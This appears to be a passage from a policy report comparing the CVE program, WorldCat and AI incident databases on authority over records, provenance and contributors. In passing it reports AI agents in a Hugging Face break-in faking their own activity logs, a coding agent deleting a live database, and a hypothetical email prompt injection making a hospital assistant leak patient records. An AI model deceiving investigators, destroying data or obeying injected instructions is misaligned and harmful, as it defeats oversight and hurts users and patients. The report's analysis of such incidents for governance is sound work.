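Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless defend using such data. They argue that harm from AI is so underreported that even a database that counts some incidents more than once is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

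This holds only if the registry's extra entries, which are duplicates or articles that describe no particular event, do not outnumber the events it missed. If *N* events happened, and the registry missed *M* of them and contains *E* extra entries, it has *N* − *M* + *E* entries, which is more than *N* whenever *E* is larger than *M*.

For chatbots and self-harm, the condition almost certainly holds. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in about 4 million conversations with US users in 2025. AIM's 77 entries, like the counts of 3 and 6, are so far below that figure that as lower bounds they are of very little use for judging the scale of the problem. The researchers accept that recorded incidents currently have a limited effect on their estimates.

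The condition fails for famous events. AIM has duplicate records of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, but there were no unreported break-ins by the same agents at the same company to offset them. Heavy coverage tends to raise *E* and lower *M*, while the reverse is true of harms that get little coverage, such as the credit-scoring model in the earlier example. If the extra records of the break-in happened to balance several missing cases of this kind, the total would be right, but it would still mislead an official who used it to choose between cybersecurity and fair lending.

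Removing duplicates solves only part of the problem. Kumar and colleagues note that duplicate reports in their own registry cannot show how many events went undiscovered or undisclosed.

Trends are affected too. Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods is safer than relying on totals, because a constant bias cancels out, but the bias in AIM's counts does not seem to be constant. Its entries on chatbots and self-harm rose almost tenfold between 2024 and 2025, while individual cases tripled in both databases, from one to three in AIM and from two to six in AIID. Most of the tenfold rise therefore seems to have come from extra coverage of the subject, though the case counts are tiny.

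The best remaining argument for collecting too much is that duplicate and irrelevant entries are easier to fix than missing ones. A researcher can merge the two Bitcoin entries or delete a politician's speech years later, but may never find a local scam report that nobody collected. Allmendinger and colleagues showed that this cleaning is feasible and published the cleaned data. AIM makes the work harder than necessary by limiting downloads to 100 results at a time.

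## The case for dividing authority among many organisations

The company behind a product often knows more about its failures, and sooner, than any journalist. Supporters of divided authority want that company to write the record itself under common rules, with another organisation ready to step in if the company won't. The main example is the CVE list of software vulnerabilities. Kapko (2026) reports in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products* that more than 550 organisations can publish to the list.

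### Roles and scopes

Each of these CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) answers to others above it. The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August 2026 and sets out the roles:

| Role | Who holds it | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Board | People from software and security companies and US agencies, plus some independents | Approves the rules and exceptions to them, has the last word on scopes, can remove a CNA |
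| Secretariat | MITRE | Gives final approval to each CNA's scope |
| Top-level Root | MITRE, among others | Oversees Roots and approves any extra rules they make |
| Root | For example INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute | Supervises a group of CNAs and reviews their breaches |
| CNA | Software makers, open-source projects, security researchers, national response teams | Assigns identifiers and publishes records within its scope |
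| CNA of last resort | MITRE, among others | Assigns identifiers when no other CNA can or will |

A CNA's scope is a short public statement of which flaws it covers. A software maker's scope is usually its own products. A company that looks for flaws in other people's software may have a mixed scope. The CVE Program's *Wiz Added as CVE Numbering Authority (CNA)* (2024) gives the security company Wiz authority over its own products, and over flaws that Wiz finds or receives from others, as long as no other CNA covers them. When two scopes overlap and the CNAs cannot agree, the lowest body that supervises both decides.

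A CNA can change its supervisor without leaving the list. *We have moved to ENISA as its Root CNA* describes how DIVD, a Dutch group, switched from MITRE to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. DIVD thought disclosing flaws was too important to depend on one organisation in one country, and mentioned budget cuts and shifting priorities in the United States.

The Board may not apply new rules to identifiers that CNAs have already assigned or to records they have already published. The OECD, by contrast, used a new method to relabel old entries in its AI monitor. The Board's restriction protects anyone who relies on an identifier, since a rule change cannot make it invalid. However, the list mixes records made under several sets of rules, so a change in yearly totals may partly reflect a change in the rules.

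### One report's path through the chain

KrakenD is a Spanish company whose software manages traffic between apps and the services behind them. When it became a CNA, the CVE Program listed its scope as three named products, its Root as INCIBE and its top-level Root as MITRE.

Suppose a researcher finds that one of those products exposes passwords. She looks up KrakenD in the public list of CNAs and writes to the contact address there. As the CNA with the most appropriate scope, KrakenD has the right of first refusal, meaning it gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If it confirms the flaw and assigns one, it must tell the researcher the identifier. Once it has announced the flaw under that identifier, it has 72 hours to publish the record. The record must name at least one affected product and link to a public document that supports its content.

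If the flaw is already public and KrakenD declines to assign an identifier or doesn't respond within 72 hours, INCIBE must judge for itself whether the flaw is real. If it decides that it is, it must, within 72 hours of learning of the refusal, direct the CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to assign an identifier.

The researcher has fewer options when the flaw is still secret. If KrakenD denies that the flaw exists, she must use the program's dispute procedure. If KrakenD admits the flaw but would rather not assign an identifier, a researcher who works for a CNA with a suitable scope can assign one there or turn to the CNA of last resort. She could also publish what she found, which would start the 72-hour clock but reveal the flaw to attackers before KrakenD had fixed it.

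KrakenD can lose its right of first refusal by attaching conditions to it. For instance, if it accepted reports only from people who had promised to keep them secret, the researcher could go straight to another CNA. The Board added this rule in the August 2026 version. If the flaw turned out to be in a component made by another CNA, that CNA would have the right of first refusal instead.

Companies that have not joined have no such right. When the CVE Program announced an earlier version of the rules in 2024, it warned that it would not contact these companies before assigning an identifier. The CNA of last resort may skip notifying them to save effort, but other CNAs should make a reasonable attempt.

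If KrakenD broke the rules seriously or repeatedly, INCIBE would have to review its conduct, and the Board could remove it. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August, a removed CNA returns the identifiers it has reserved but not used, and the program rejects them.

### Knowledge, scale and ownership

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Kapko that suppliers make sense as CNAs if people can trust them to keep accurate records. They know the code, can confirm the flaw and can connect it to the affected versions and the fix. Similarly, Waymo knew its car's speed in the Santa Monica crash, while AIID's editor had two news stories to work from.

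The second argument is that capacity grows with membership. Each new member brings its own staff, so MITRE doesn't have to hire an editor for every new software company. The CVE Program's *News & Events* (2021) counted 182 CNAs in September 2021, about a third of the present number.

The work is very unevenly spread, though. GitHub, which hosts software projects, had published more than 7,000 identifiers in 2026 by August, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Kapko found that some CNAs had disclosed no flaws in their own products for years. A programme with many members can therefore still depend heavily on a few of them.

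Adding members also doesn't help much when the members are overloaded. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July on flaws that AI finds, some participants said the number of reports had grown tenfold or more. Daniel Larson of the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that CNAs of last resort depend on suppliers to check findings, and that overloaded suppliers may not do so in time. AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects and in components where nobody is clearly responsible for the identifier.

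Anthropic's disclosure dashboard gives an idea of the load. The company's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in other people's software. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic reported 1,862 findings to the software's maintainers after outside review and another 3,225 directly, with a warning that the direct reports may contain false positives.

The program responded by bringing the AI companies into the existing system. For six months, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets them assign identifiers to flaws they find in other people's products. They must have people validate the findings, and they may not assign an identifier if the supplier is a CNA. Suppliers outside the program get 72 hours to arrange an identifier through a CNA of their choice. This keeps authority with the suppliers, but it does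 not help a volunteer maintainer who receives hundreds of valid reports.

The third argument is that dividing authority makes one organisation responsible for correcting each record. A CVE record belongs to the CNA that published it, and that CNA must give the public a contact address for questions about it. If another CNA had the more appropriate scope when the record was made, the Root should transfer the record to that CNA. When an owner fails to make a critical correction, a top-level Root can ask the Secretariat to make it. By contrast, nobody at the OECD decided that the Taiwanese scam in its monitor was an incident, so nobody there can explain the classification.

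Ownership also lets outsiders compare the owners. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitHub, Inc* (2026) checked the severity ratings on 40 of GitHub's records. Each rating has eight parts, and NIST agreed with GitHub on 261 of the 320 parts, or 81.6%. In one disagreement, NIST found it unclear whether the attack crossed a security boundary, so some of the disagreements may come from missing detail rather than poor judgement.

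### Suppliers that judge their own flaws

The main objection is that a supplier has a reason to deny or play down its own mistakes. The program itself appealed to that motive in its 2024 announcement, when it recommended that companies become CNAs so that they could "control the message".

Kapko's article is about Flock, which makes license-plate readers and other surveillance equipment for police and became a CNA in autumn 2026. The security researcher Zach Edwards told him that CNAs are "essentially grading their own homework". Moussouris worried more about immature suppliers than about suppliers in general, because a CNA writes the description of a flaw and often sets its severity score. An inexperienced company may get these wrong out of ignorance or to make the flaw look minor.

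In 2025, Flock submitted several flaws that researchers had found in its devices to the US National Vulnerability Database, but called them immaterial because an attacker would need physical access. Moussouris replied that the cameras are on poles on public streets. The CVE rules partly support Flock. A CNA should not treat a physical attack as a vulnerability unless the product has a security feature, claim or policy meant to resist it. A cautious and honest supplier could therefore reach the same conclusion as one trying to protect its reputation, and an outsider would struggle to tell them apart.

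The strongest safeguard is that a supplier cannot use its right of first refusal to block an identifier, at least once a flaw is public. Under the rules, other CNAs should agree when a supplier determines that a vulnerability exists, but there is no matching rule for accepting a denial. A CNA that remains unsure after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier. A supplier must also publish its security information where anyone can read it without logging in, and this information must not contradict the CVE record.

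These safeguards are much weaker while a flaw is secret. Flock's disclosure policy reserves the right to withhold publication if it sees a safety risk to police or the public. A CNA's policy must not stop it from following the CVE rules, but those rules only recommend that it disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm. The 2024 announcement let the CNA decide what counts as "significant harm". Flock could probably keep a serious flaw quiet without breaking any mandatory rule, as long as nobody else published it. Edwards expects some researchers to publish flaws without coordinating with the company.

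Enforcement seems to be gentle. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August describe a CNA that had been putting several flaws into one record, citing efficiency and rising volume. Participants thought this could disrupt security tools that need to identify each flaw separately. They discussed adding explanatory notes to the affected records, and planned to study how common the practice was and consult other CNAs. The minutes mention no penalty. This may be partly because the rules mostly recommend, rather than require, one record per flaw, but Board members also have some reason to be patient, since several work for companies that are CNAs, such as Microsoft and Red Hat.

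It is hard to say how much damage the conflict of interest does. Moussouris and Edwards explain why a supplier might play down a flaw, but neither estimates how often this happens. NIST's comparison doesn't settle the question either, because GitHub publishes many records for software it did not write. Limiting the comparison to suppliers that rate only their own products would make it a better test.

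### Who would hold the scope for an AI product

CVE covers AI products, and a CNA may not refuse an identifier solely because a product uses AI. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, studied AI-related records going back to 2021. But to receive an identifier, a flaw must be a security weakness, and the supplier usually decides first whether it is.

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, and its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), false statements by models and other safety problems (OpenAI, 2025). The general rules would probably exclude many jailbreaks too, because getting past an inherently imperfect filter should not normally count as a vulnerability.

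OpenAI also says that it will generally not reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers, a policy that is harder to defend. Microsoft 365 Copilot is also an online service, and its data leak has a CVE identifier, but a similar leak in ChatGPT might not get one. OpenAI could argue that customers don't need to do anything once it has repaired its servers. However, if a researcher published the leak, the policy might count as advance notice that OpenAI would not assign an identifier, and its Root would then have to decide.

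People also disagree over whether a model can have a vulnerability at all. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October, the program's AI working group thought that most problems arise in applications rather than in models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues this in more detail, comparing a model that follows a malicious prompt to a database. When an attacker steals data by sending malicious queries through a website, the database works as designed and the fault is in the website that passed the queries on. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model whose training data somebody has deliberately poisoned.

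The analogy is useful but incomplete. Developers train models to resist malicious instructions, and application builders may rely on that training. If one version of a model were much easier to manipulate than the previous one, the flaw would be specific to that model and its developer could fix it. Such a flaw would come close to meeting NVIDIA's own test, which is whether an identifier would help users find and repair a problem in a particular model.

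Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' emails, and a software company built the assistant on another firm's language model. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant reveals a patient's records.

The assistant would fall within the software company's scope. If the flaw were in the model and the model's maker were a CNA, the company would have to notify the maker and give it the first chance to assign an identifier. Under the rules, each vulnerable application gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use the model, and otherwise one identifier covers them all. A CNA that can't tell should treat the applications separately, so in a doubtful case the software company would probably hold the record.

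The hospital has no role in this unless it is a CNA. CVE covers products, and a product that was never publicly available should not get an identifier, even if its maker finds a flaw. CVE would exclude the lender's credit-scoring model from the earlier example for that reason if the lender had built it for its own use. It would also exclude the model because discrimination is not a security flaw.

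An incident registry that left out the organisations that use AI would have a serious gap. If an AI system leaks a hospital's patient records, only the hospital can say whose records leaked and what happened to those patients. But the hospital would have an even stronger reason than a software maker to play down the leak. An incident record may help an injured person sue, which is the risk that McGregor blames for companies' silence, whereas a flaw record often describes something the supplier has already repaired.

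The safeguard against a supplier's denial would be weaker too. A researcher can often prove a software flaw by demonstrating the attack, but a patient usually needs the hospital's logs to prove that an assistant leaked her records. A Root would therefore have much less evidence when it reviewed a refusal.

A CVE pilot might help with the question of who has authority over a record. An entry in the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describes how suppliers in the pilot add their own sections to a record, explaining how a flaw in someone else's component affects their products. In an incident registry, the model's maker, the software company and the hospital could each be responsible for a section of the same record, without first agreeing on whose fault the leak was. The patient would still need someone with the authority to write her side, such as a regulator or an independent editor.

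## The case for a members' cooperative

Each CVE record belongs to the organisation that published it. In WorldCat, the shared library catalogue, thousands of libraries use the same record, and many of them are allowed to correct it. The argument for this arrangement is that people who rely on a record in their daily work have the best reason to keep it accurate.

Libraries started WorldCat to avoid repeating one another's work. According to Ohio University's *University Libraries’ Extraordinary Legacy*, the Ohio College Association approved the formation of OCLC, the cooperative that runs it, in 1966. Members would catalogue their holdings in one central database "instead of individually", according to an early brochure.

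Suppose a library buys Michael Buckland's *Redesigning Library Services* (1992). If no other member has the book yet, the library's cataloguer describes it in WorldCat, with its author, title, publisher, length and subjects. Every library that buys it later copies this description, called the master record, into its own catalogue and adds itself to the list of libraries that own the book. A library may change its own copy freely, but a change to the master record reaches everyone who later searches WorldCat or copies the record, so OCLC restricts who may edit it.

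### Who may change a master record

In the early years, a library that found a mistake in another library's record had to report it to OCLC's staff. Libraries still send such reports. In *Quality Control Efforts for WorldCat*, Block (2005) describes the six-person section she managed and gives a total of 65,516 reports in one year. Colleagues in other sections helped, but without them each of the six would have had more than 40 reports to handle every working day.

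Over time OCLC passed more of this work to its members. Most of the dates below come from OCLC's *Virtual AskQC Office Hours* (2018).

| Year | Programme | What it let members do |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Enhance | Libraries that passed a test could edit other libraries' records |
| 1985 | Minimal-Level Upgrade | Any library with full cataloguing rights could complete very brief records |
| 1991 | Database Enrichment | The same libraries could add certain missing details to other records |
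| 1994 | National Level Enhance | Selected staff of the Library of Congress and some other expert cataloguers could edit records at any level of completeness |
| 2009 | Expert Community | Any cataloguer with full rights could change almost any part of most records |
| 2013 | Member Merge | Trained libraries could join duplicate records |

To join Enhance, a library sent OCLC 10 to 15 recent records that it had written from scratch, with a separate set for each kind of material, such as books or maps (McDanold's 2007 notes, *Enhance Sharing Session at ALA Annual*).

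As of 2009, OCLC gave its most serious consideration to libraries that scored 80 to 100 on the sample and decided case by case on those that scored 50 to 80. It asked libraries that scored below 50 not to reapply for 12 months.

Libraries, rather than individual cataloguers, earned Enhance status. OCLC expected each library to check its own work, decide which staff could edit, and pass the job on when somebody retired. It also taught editors that they could delete a subject heading that was plainly wrong, but that if the choice was a matter of judgement, it was prudent to leave the existing heading and add another.

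Few libraries took the test. Block counted 181 library codes with Enhance rights in June 2005, in a cooperative with thousands of members. Melissa (2009), who catalogued at a library without Enhance status, wrote on her blog that she had seldom fixed shared records because it took too much effort to work out which changes she could make. She also had no time to send in error reports, some of which needed faxed proof.

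In June 2008, cataloguers discussing wider editing rights asked for checks and balances and a way to repair damage, according to the minutes (OCLC 2008). At the time, OCLC could restore old data for 100 days, and it planned to lengthen that period. In February 2009 it began a six-month trial in which any cataloguer with full rights could edit most master records without applying.

By July, about 1,500 institutions had made at least one change, and only 200 to 300 of them had Enhance status. McDanold (2009) reported in *OCLC Enhance Sharing Session* that there were 17,000 to 18,000 changes a month from March. She also noted some minor "replace wars", in which libraries overwrote each other's changes, usually because their preferences differed.

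OCLC judged the trial a success and made the new rights permanent. According to OCLC's *Guidelines for experts*, the trial brought more and faster corrections. *WorldCat Quality* (Calhoun and Patton, 2011) counts just over 1 million member edits in fiscal 2011, nearly double the figure for 2008, though this total includes edits made under Enhance and other older programmes. Neither source gives a rate of mistaken edits, and OCLC had planned to evaluate the trial largely with statistics on what members changed. The evidence that open editing led to more edits is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the edits were good.

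The trial also casts some doubt on the need for a test, since most of the institutions that took part had never passed one and OCLC saw little misuse. But the editors were professional cataloguers working under their library's account, so OCLC could contact the library if something went wrong. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has no equivalent contact for its anonymous contributors.

Some records stayed closed to most members. The Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC) is a group of libraries that follow stricter common standards. Its branches include BIBCO for books and other single works, CONSER for journals and other serials, and NACO for the standard forms of names. According to OCLC's *Quality Assurance*, CONSER began in the early 1970s as a project to make serial records machine-readable and joined the PCC in October 1997.

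The Program for Cooperative Cataloging (PCC) asks each member library to name a contact person, who coordinates training and removes simple errors from records before they go to review. The library must also keep contributing so that its staff don't lose their skills. Other libraries may add a summary or a missing subject heading to a PCC record, but they may not rewrite it. OCLC (2025) confirmed in June that a library outside CONSER must still email OCLC to correct a CONSER record, much as libraries did in the early years.

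OCLC was slowest to share the power to merge records. The first group of institutions was the universities of Chicago, Pennsylvania and Washington, and the University of California, San Diego (OCLC 2014). Their cataloguers first judged sets of possible duplicates, and OCLC checked their decisions before it let them merge anything. They learned to do it very well, but OCLC (2015) reported at a meeting that the training had taken both sides much more work than expected, and questioned whether the results were worth it. Adolfo Tarango, from San Diego, argued there that the effort would save time later and that OCLC should bring in many more institutions.

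The programme restarted in 2017, and OCLC (2020) counted 45 participating institutions three years later. Only PCC members may join. OCLC (2023) says one of its reviewers works with each new participant for a trial period of at least several months.

### Why libraries do the work

At its best, this arrangement gives the most sensitive editing rights to people who have shown they can use them, and has experienced cataloguers check newcomers' work. It also rewards each library with a better record for something it owns. Block described this reward as a financial saving, because a library that can accept a record as it stands doesn't have to pay someone to check and complete it.

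Correcting a shared record can take little extra effort because the cataloguer is already looking at it. Marcus Jun, of a group of university libraries in Washington, DC, told OCLC's 2020 meeting that he merges duplicates as he comes across them while cataloguing e-books. The Orbis Cascade Alliance, a consortium of libraries, requires its members to make corrections in WorldCat itself. Its *Cataloging at the WorldCat Level* justifies this partly by the benefit to the consortium's own users, who also find books through Google and other services that use OCLC's data.

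From 1985, OCLC gave libraries financial credits for their contributions. It reported $16.4 million in credits for fiscal 2013, mostly for cataloguing and for sharing books between libraries. Libraries had earned these credits per transaction, but by then they paid OCLC by subscription, so OCLC (2013) announced that it would phase the credits out from July 2014. Each library would instead get a flat-rate credit, however many records it edited.

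OCLC reported that edits rose from slightly over 1 million in fiscal 2014 to just under 1.2 million in fiscal 2015, and took this as a sign of its members' cooperative spirit. If libraries had been editing mainly for the credits, the number should have fallen. The evidence is imperfect because libraries could choose to make the change a year later, so some may still have earned credits per edit in fiscal 2015, and there was no comparison group. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that members worked only for payment.

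There are no penalties for bad work either. Jay Weitz of OCLC told members in 2014 that penalties for poor records or faulty edits would be impossible to administer. If OCLC staff see a pattern of bad edits from one library, they may ask it to stop, and other members can correct the records.

A system that relies on direct benefit is also limited, because members mostly fix the records they are using. Nobody has the same reason to repair a record for a book that no library is currently cataloguing. Andrea Morrison of Indiana University at first spent about 20 minutes a day merging duplicates. To save time, she later did this every few days and only for certain types of material.

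### Thin records, national practices and central software

Some contributors to WorldCat don't benefit from writing good records. Booksellers and publishers supply brief records for new and forthcoming titles so that libraries can order them early. Calhoun and Patton estimated that vendors had supplied 1.59% of the whole database by 2011. Among records for items published since 2010, OCLC attributed 13.21% to vendors and publishers as of May 2023, 61.56% to OCLC and its member libraries, and most of the rest to national libraries.

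Many vendor records contain so little data that they are hard for software to match with existing ones. In 2015 OCLC asked cataloguers who found a bad vendor record to clear its contents with a tool and then describe the item properly, instead of creating a second record. This shifts work from the vendor to a member library.

National libraries, which add records in bulk, brought a different problem. In June 2009, for example, the French national library agreed to contribute an estimated 13.2 million records. The share of non-English material in WorldCat rose from 36% to 57% between 1998 and 2010. A French cataloguer describes an English book in French, with French subject headings, so that record can't replace the English one. Members urged OCLC to keep both, and since 2003 it has treated them as parallel records, not duplicates.

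This was a sensible compromise, but it weakened the idea of one master record per edition. By 2011 the list of libraries that owned the 1992 printed edition of Buckland's book was split across six records. A reader in North America who chose the wrong one might conclude that no library nearby had the book. Calhoun and Patton declared an end to relying on a single master record, and OCLC began to group related records under a common identifier.

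Members' ability to correct each other also depended on language. In 2014 a cataloguer complained of being unable to correct mistakes in foreign-language records, and OCLC replied that its staff did little or no editing of records catalogued in languages other than English. Calhoun and Patton called OCLC's traditional approach to quality "English-language-centric". In a 2008 survey, 76% of North American respondents rated their satisfaction with WorldCat's data at 8 or more out of 10, compared with 65% elsewhere, though the survey doesn't show how much of the gap came from language.

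Growth on this scale has also moved much of the maintenance from members to central software. OCLC reported that 25.3 million records were added in one recent year. Members edited almost 1.2 million records in fiscal 2015, while OCLC (2026) reported that its own team enriched more than 291 million between July 2025 and February 2026. These figures are not equivalent, because one automatic change can add the same kind of link to millions of records, while a cataloguer may spend an hour rewriting one. The figures for merging are more directly comparable. Members had merged 55,563 records by June 2020, about seven years after the first pilot, according to OCLC (2020). OCLC's machine-learning software removed over 9.7 million duplicates in 2025, which on average matches the members' total about every two days.

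Members now help to train and check that software. OCLC's *Implementing AI to further scale and accelerate WorldCat de-duplication* reports that more than 300 people judged about 34,000 duplicates, and that Member Merge libraries verified the results of a later version. Rajapatirana (2025), in *Scaling de-duplication in WorldCat*, argues that this frees cataloguers to do more valuable work for their own communities. She directs WorldCat's data management, so she has an interest in the new method, but the figures support her claim. The drawback is that fewer corrections come from someone with the book in hand, which was the original advantage of asking members.

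### Who would join a cooperative for AI incidents

A library has to describe the books it buys whether or not it shares the descriptions. If it does this work in WorldCat, the shared record is a by-product and is unlikely to get the library sued. An AI developer may also have to write an account of a failure so that its engineers can fix the problem, but publishing that account carries the legal risk that McGregor blames for companies' silence.

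The developer also learns nothing from its own record, because it already knows what happened. It would learn more from other companies' records, but if the registry is public it can read those without contributing any. For example, Replit's competitors could use a detailed account of how its coding agent deleted a live database, but writing one would embarrass Replit and perhaps expose it to legal costs.

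MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative reduces both problems by sharing anonymised accounts with members only. That gives companies a reason to take part, but the initiative can't serve as a public registry.

The people who use incident records are more promising members than the companies named in them. Several research groups, including those of Allmendinger, Kumar and Mengesha, have separately cleaned up much the same data. If they had been able to correct the original databases, the next researcher could have started from the cleaned records. OCLC's founders wanted to spare libraries this kind of duplicated work.

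Enhance suggests how such members could earn the right to edit. A university could submit 10 or 15 sample records, and an experienced editor could check whether each date, name and hedge matched its sources. AIID's written rules would give both sides a common standard. The editor would find it harder to score decisions about what counts as an incident, because even trained annotators disagree on how to classify difficult cases. With editing rights, the two universities whose collections are still in AIID's queue could enter the records themselves. The institution would hold the rights, so it would have to replace any editor who left, which would make the database less dependent on two people.

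It is doubtful that enough institutions would do this for long. A library catalogues new books every week, while a research group may use incident data for one paper and move on. Insurers, regulators and hospitals that buy AI systems might need the data for longer. A hospital choosing an AI assistant to answer patients' emails would want accurate records of leaks at other hospitals. It might help maintain those records, but it would have little reason to report its own leaks.

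These members would also care what records said about them, whereas a library seldom has a stake in what a book's record says. OCLC lets any cataloguer with full rights change almost any part of most records, and relies on goodwill and later corrections. An incident registry would need at least one stricter rule, barring members from editing records about themselves or their competitors.

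## Who contributes, and how the origin of each statement is recorded

A registry can bar members from editing records about themselves only if it knows who made each edit. Other provenance information also matters to readers.

Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour when it touched the child in Santa Monica. An editor of the AI Incident Database (AIID) might add this speed to the entry, then replace it a year later because federal investigators had published a different one. The record should identify Waymo as the source of the first figure and the editor as the person who entered it, and show both figures and the date of the change. Readers could then see that the first figure came from the company under investigation, and a researcher who had used it could find out why the entry no longer matched her paper.

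### How four registries store it

| | Source of a fact | Who entered it | History of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCat | Usually the book itself | Code of the institution | Codes of the institutions that modified the record |
| CVE | Links to public documents | Name of the organisation behind each section | Date of each section's latest update |
| AIID | Full text of each source report | Submitter's name, unless anonymous | Editors' notes, mostly optional |
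| AIR | Web page and a word-for-word quotation | One curator, with a second reviewer | Saved merge decisions and corrections |

Libraries don't need to say much about their sources because anyone with a copy of the book can check the description. By convention, cataloguers put a detail in square brackets if it doesn't come from the book itself, such as a publication date they inferred. Each WorldCat record also has a field, numbered 040, with codes for the institution that created the description, the one that entered it in the system and those that later modified it. The field doesn't show what each institution changed, so if a record with eight codes gives the wrong publisher, a cataloguer can't tell from the field which library made the mistake.

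The CVE list is more precise about authorship because each organisation's statements stay in a separate section. The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that assigned the identifier writes one section, and other organisations approved by the program, called Authorized Data Publishers, write their own. If one of them rates a flaw as more severe than the supplier did, both ratings stay in the record under their publishers' names. This is useful in a system where suppliers judge their own flaws. However, authors don't have to say which linked document supports which statement.

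AIID keeps the whole text of each source report, so a reader can still check it if the publisher deletes the article. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat copying as preservation, so editors may remove advertisements and menus but may not paraphrase or "improve" the story. If a document is hard to convert to plain text, editors should keep the original file so that a colleague can verify the result.

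Editors also strip tracking tags from web links. The guide's example is a tag showing that somebody reached the page through ChatGPT. Removing the tag makes the link cleaner but discards a clue to how the contributor found the article. The loss hardly matters for a single record, but the tags would be useful evidence for someone studying whether AI search tools influence what gets into the database.

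The entries AIID's editors write are harder to trace than the source reports. For example, to find where a detail of the Santa Monica crash came from, a reader has to search both attached news stories. Under the guide, editors should correct errors openly and leave a note if they change which events an incident covers. Otherwise they should use notes sparingly, so the reason for a smaller change may not be recorded.

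### Which sources to rely on

To set up a new incident, an AIID editor chooses a "baseline report" that establishes the event, the role of AI, the harm and the date. Atherton and McGregor rank the candidates:

1. A primary public document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing, an official investigation or a company's disclosure.
2. An independent report with clear sourcing and a stable public address.
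3. A specialised or local source with facts that nobody else has.
4. A first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and the editor can preserve or corroborate it.

When sources are of similar quality, editors should use the earliest one without a paywall. The Santa Monica entry predates this version of the guide and relies on news stories, although the regulator's notice and Waymo's blog post would both rank higher.

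The top rank includes both company disclosures and court filings. This is reasonable for establishing that an event happened, since companies seldom report accidents that didn't occur, but it is riskier for establishing the cause. The guide warns that an institution may be authoritative about what it did and still protect itself when explaining who was responsible, and it recommends combining such documents with journalism.

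Even an independent investigation can depend on the company concerned. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research carried out the main outside inquiry into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI restricted the inquiry to an 18-day period ending on 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. It also reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked. An editor who cites their report should note these limits, because readers might otherwise assume that the inquiry examined these matters and found no problems.

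The same inquiry found that the AI agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which investigators usually treat as some of the best evidence of what a system did. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, can encourage them to mislead testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to minimise the problem. For incidents involving agents, a registry may therefore need to record who or what wrote a log and whether the agent could have altered it.

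The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) has a stricter admission rule. For each record, Kumar and colleagues required at least one web page that they could retrieve and a word-for-word quotation from it that established the event or weakness. They kept 52 leads without such support in a "quarantine", excluded from all statistics. They preferred sources close to the event, such as a vendor, a researcher or a court, and accepted second-hand reports only with a medium-confidence label. Of the 487 records, 457 have high confidence and 30 have medium.

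As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, the quotation proves only that somebody made the claim, and one quotation doesn't confirm every detail in a record. A false article from a real newspaper would pass, and a convincing fake news site might too.

A preference for first-hand sources can also distort a registry's contents. In the part of AIR that covers actions by generative AI agents, 70 of the 314 high-confidence records (22%) involved actual harm, compared with 11 of the other 22 (50%), which have medium confidence. The numbers are small, but a plausible reason for the difference is that a researcher who demonstrates an attack publishes a careful account, whereas someone whose data an agent has deleted may tell only a reporter. If AIR had refused second-hand sources, it would have lost a larger share of its records of actual harm than of its demonstrations.

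Storing the source of every record also shows how much a registry depends on a few publishers. One independent research site supplied 75 of those 336 records, and none of the 75 involved actual harm. The ten largest sites supplied 170, or about half. Excluding those ten sites would raise the share of records with actual harm from 24% to 40%.

AIR also stores the origin of some labels. It tags records with categories from a list of security risks for AI agents, and saves the reason for each tag and whether a person or an automatic rule assigned it. Of the 451 tagged records, 175 have only tags assigned by rules, and a researcher who distrusts automatic tags can leave those records out. AIID's entries would benefit from something similar, since they mix editors' judgements with machine-assigned labels.

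### Anonymous and named contributors

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists companies, users and victims among those who can know something about an incident, and describes uses for their reports, from preventing a repeat to estimating risk for insurance. A registry that requires names will lose some of these contributors, because an employee may fear for her job and a victim of a deepfake may not want to be associated with it.

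How much anonymity hinders an editor depends on what the contributor provides. AIID's anonymous submissions are usually links to published articles, which an editor can read without knowing who sent them. If the contributor is the source, as when a user describes what a chatbot told her, the editor has nothing else to check and needs to know much more about her.

When reports take much less work to submit than to check, bad ones can use up reviewers' time. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, used to pay for reports of genuine flaws. Daniel Stenberg, the project's leader, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless text written by AI, and that only about one in twenty had described a real vulnerability. Each report typically occupied three or four members of a seven-person security team. Stenberg ended the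 payments in January 2026.

Requiring names probably wouldn't have prevented the bad reports. Reporters had accounts on a bug-bounty platform, but accounts were free, so a bad report had almost no consequences for its author. AI use wasn't the decisive factor either, since outside reviewers confirmed nearly all the flaws they checked that Anthropic's models had found. Anthropic arranged that review itself, and it has a reputation to lose. The important difference seems to be whether the contributor or the registry is responsible for checking reports.

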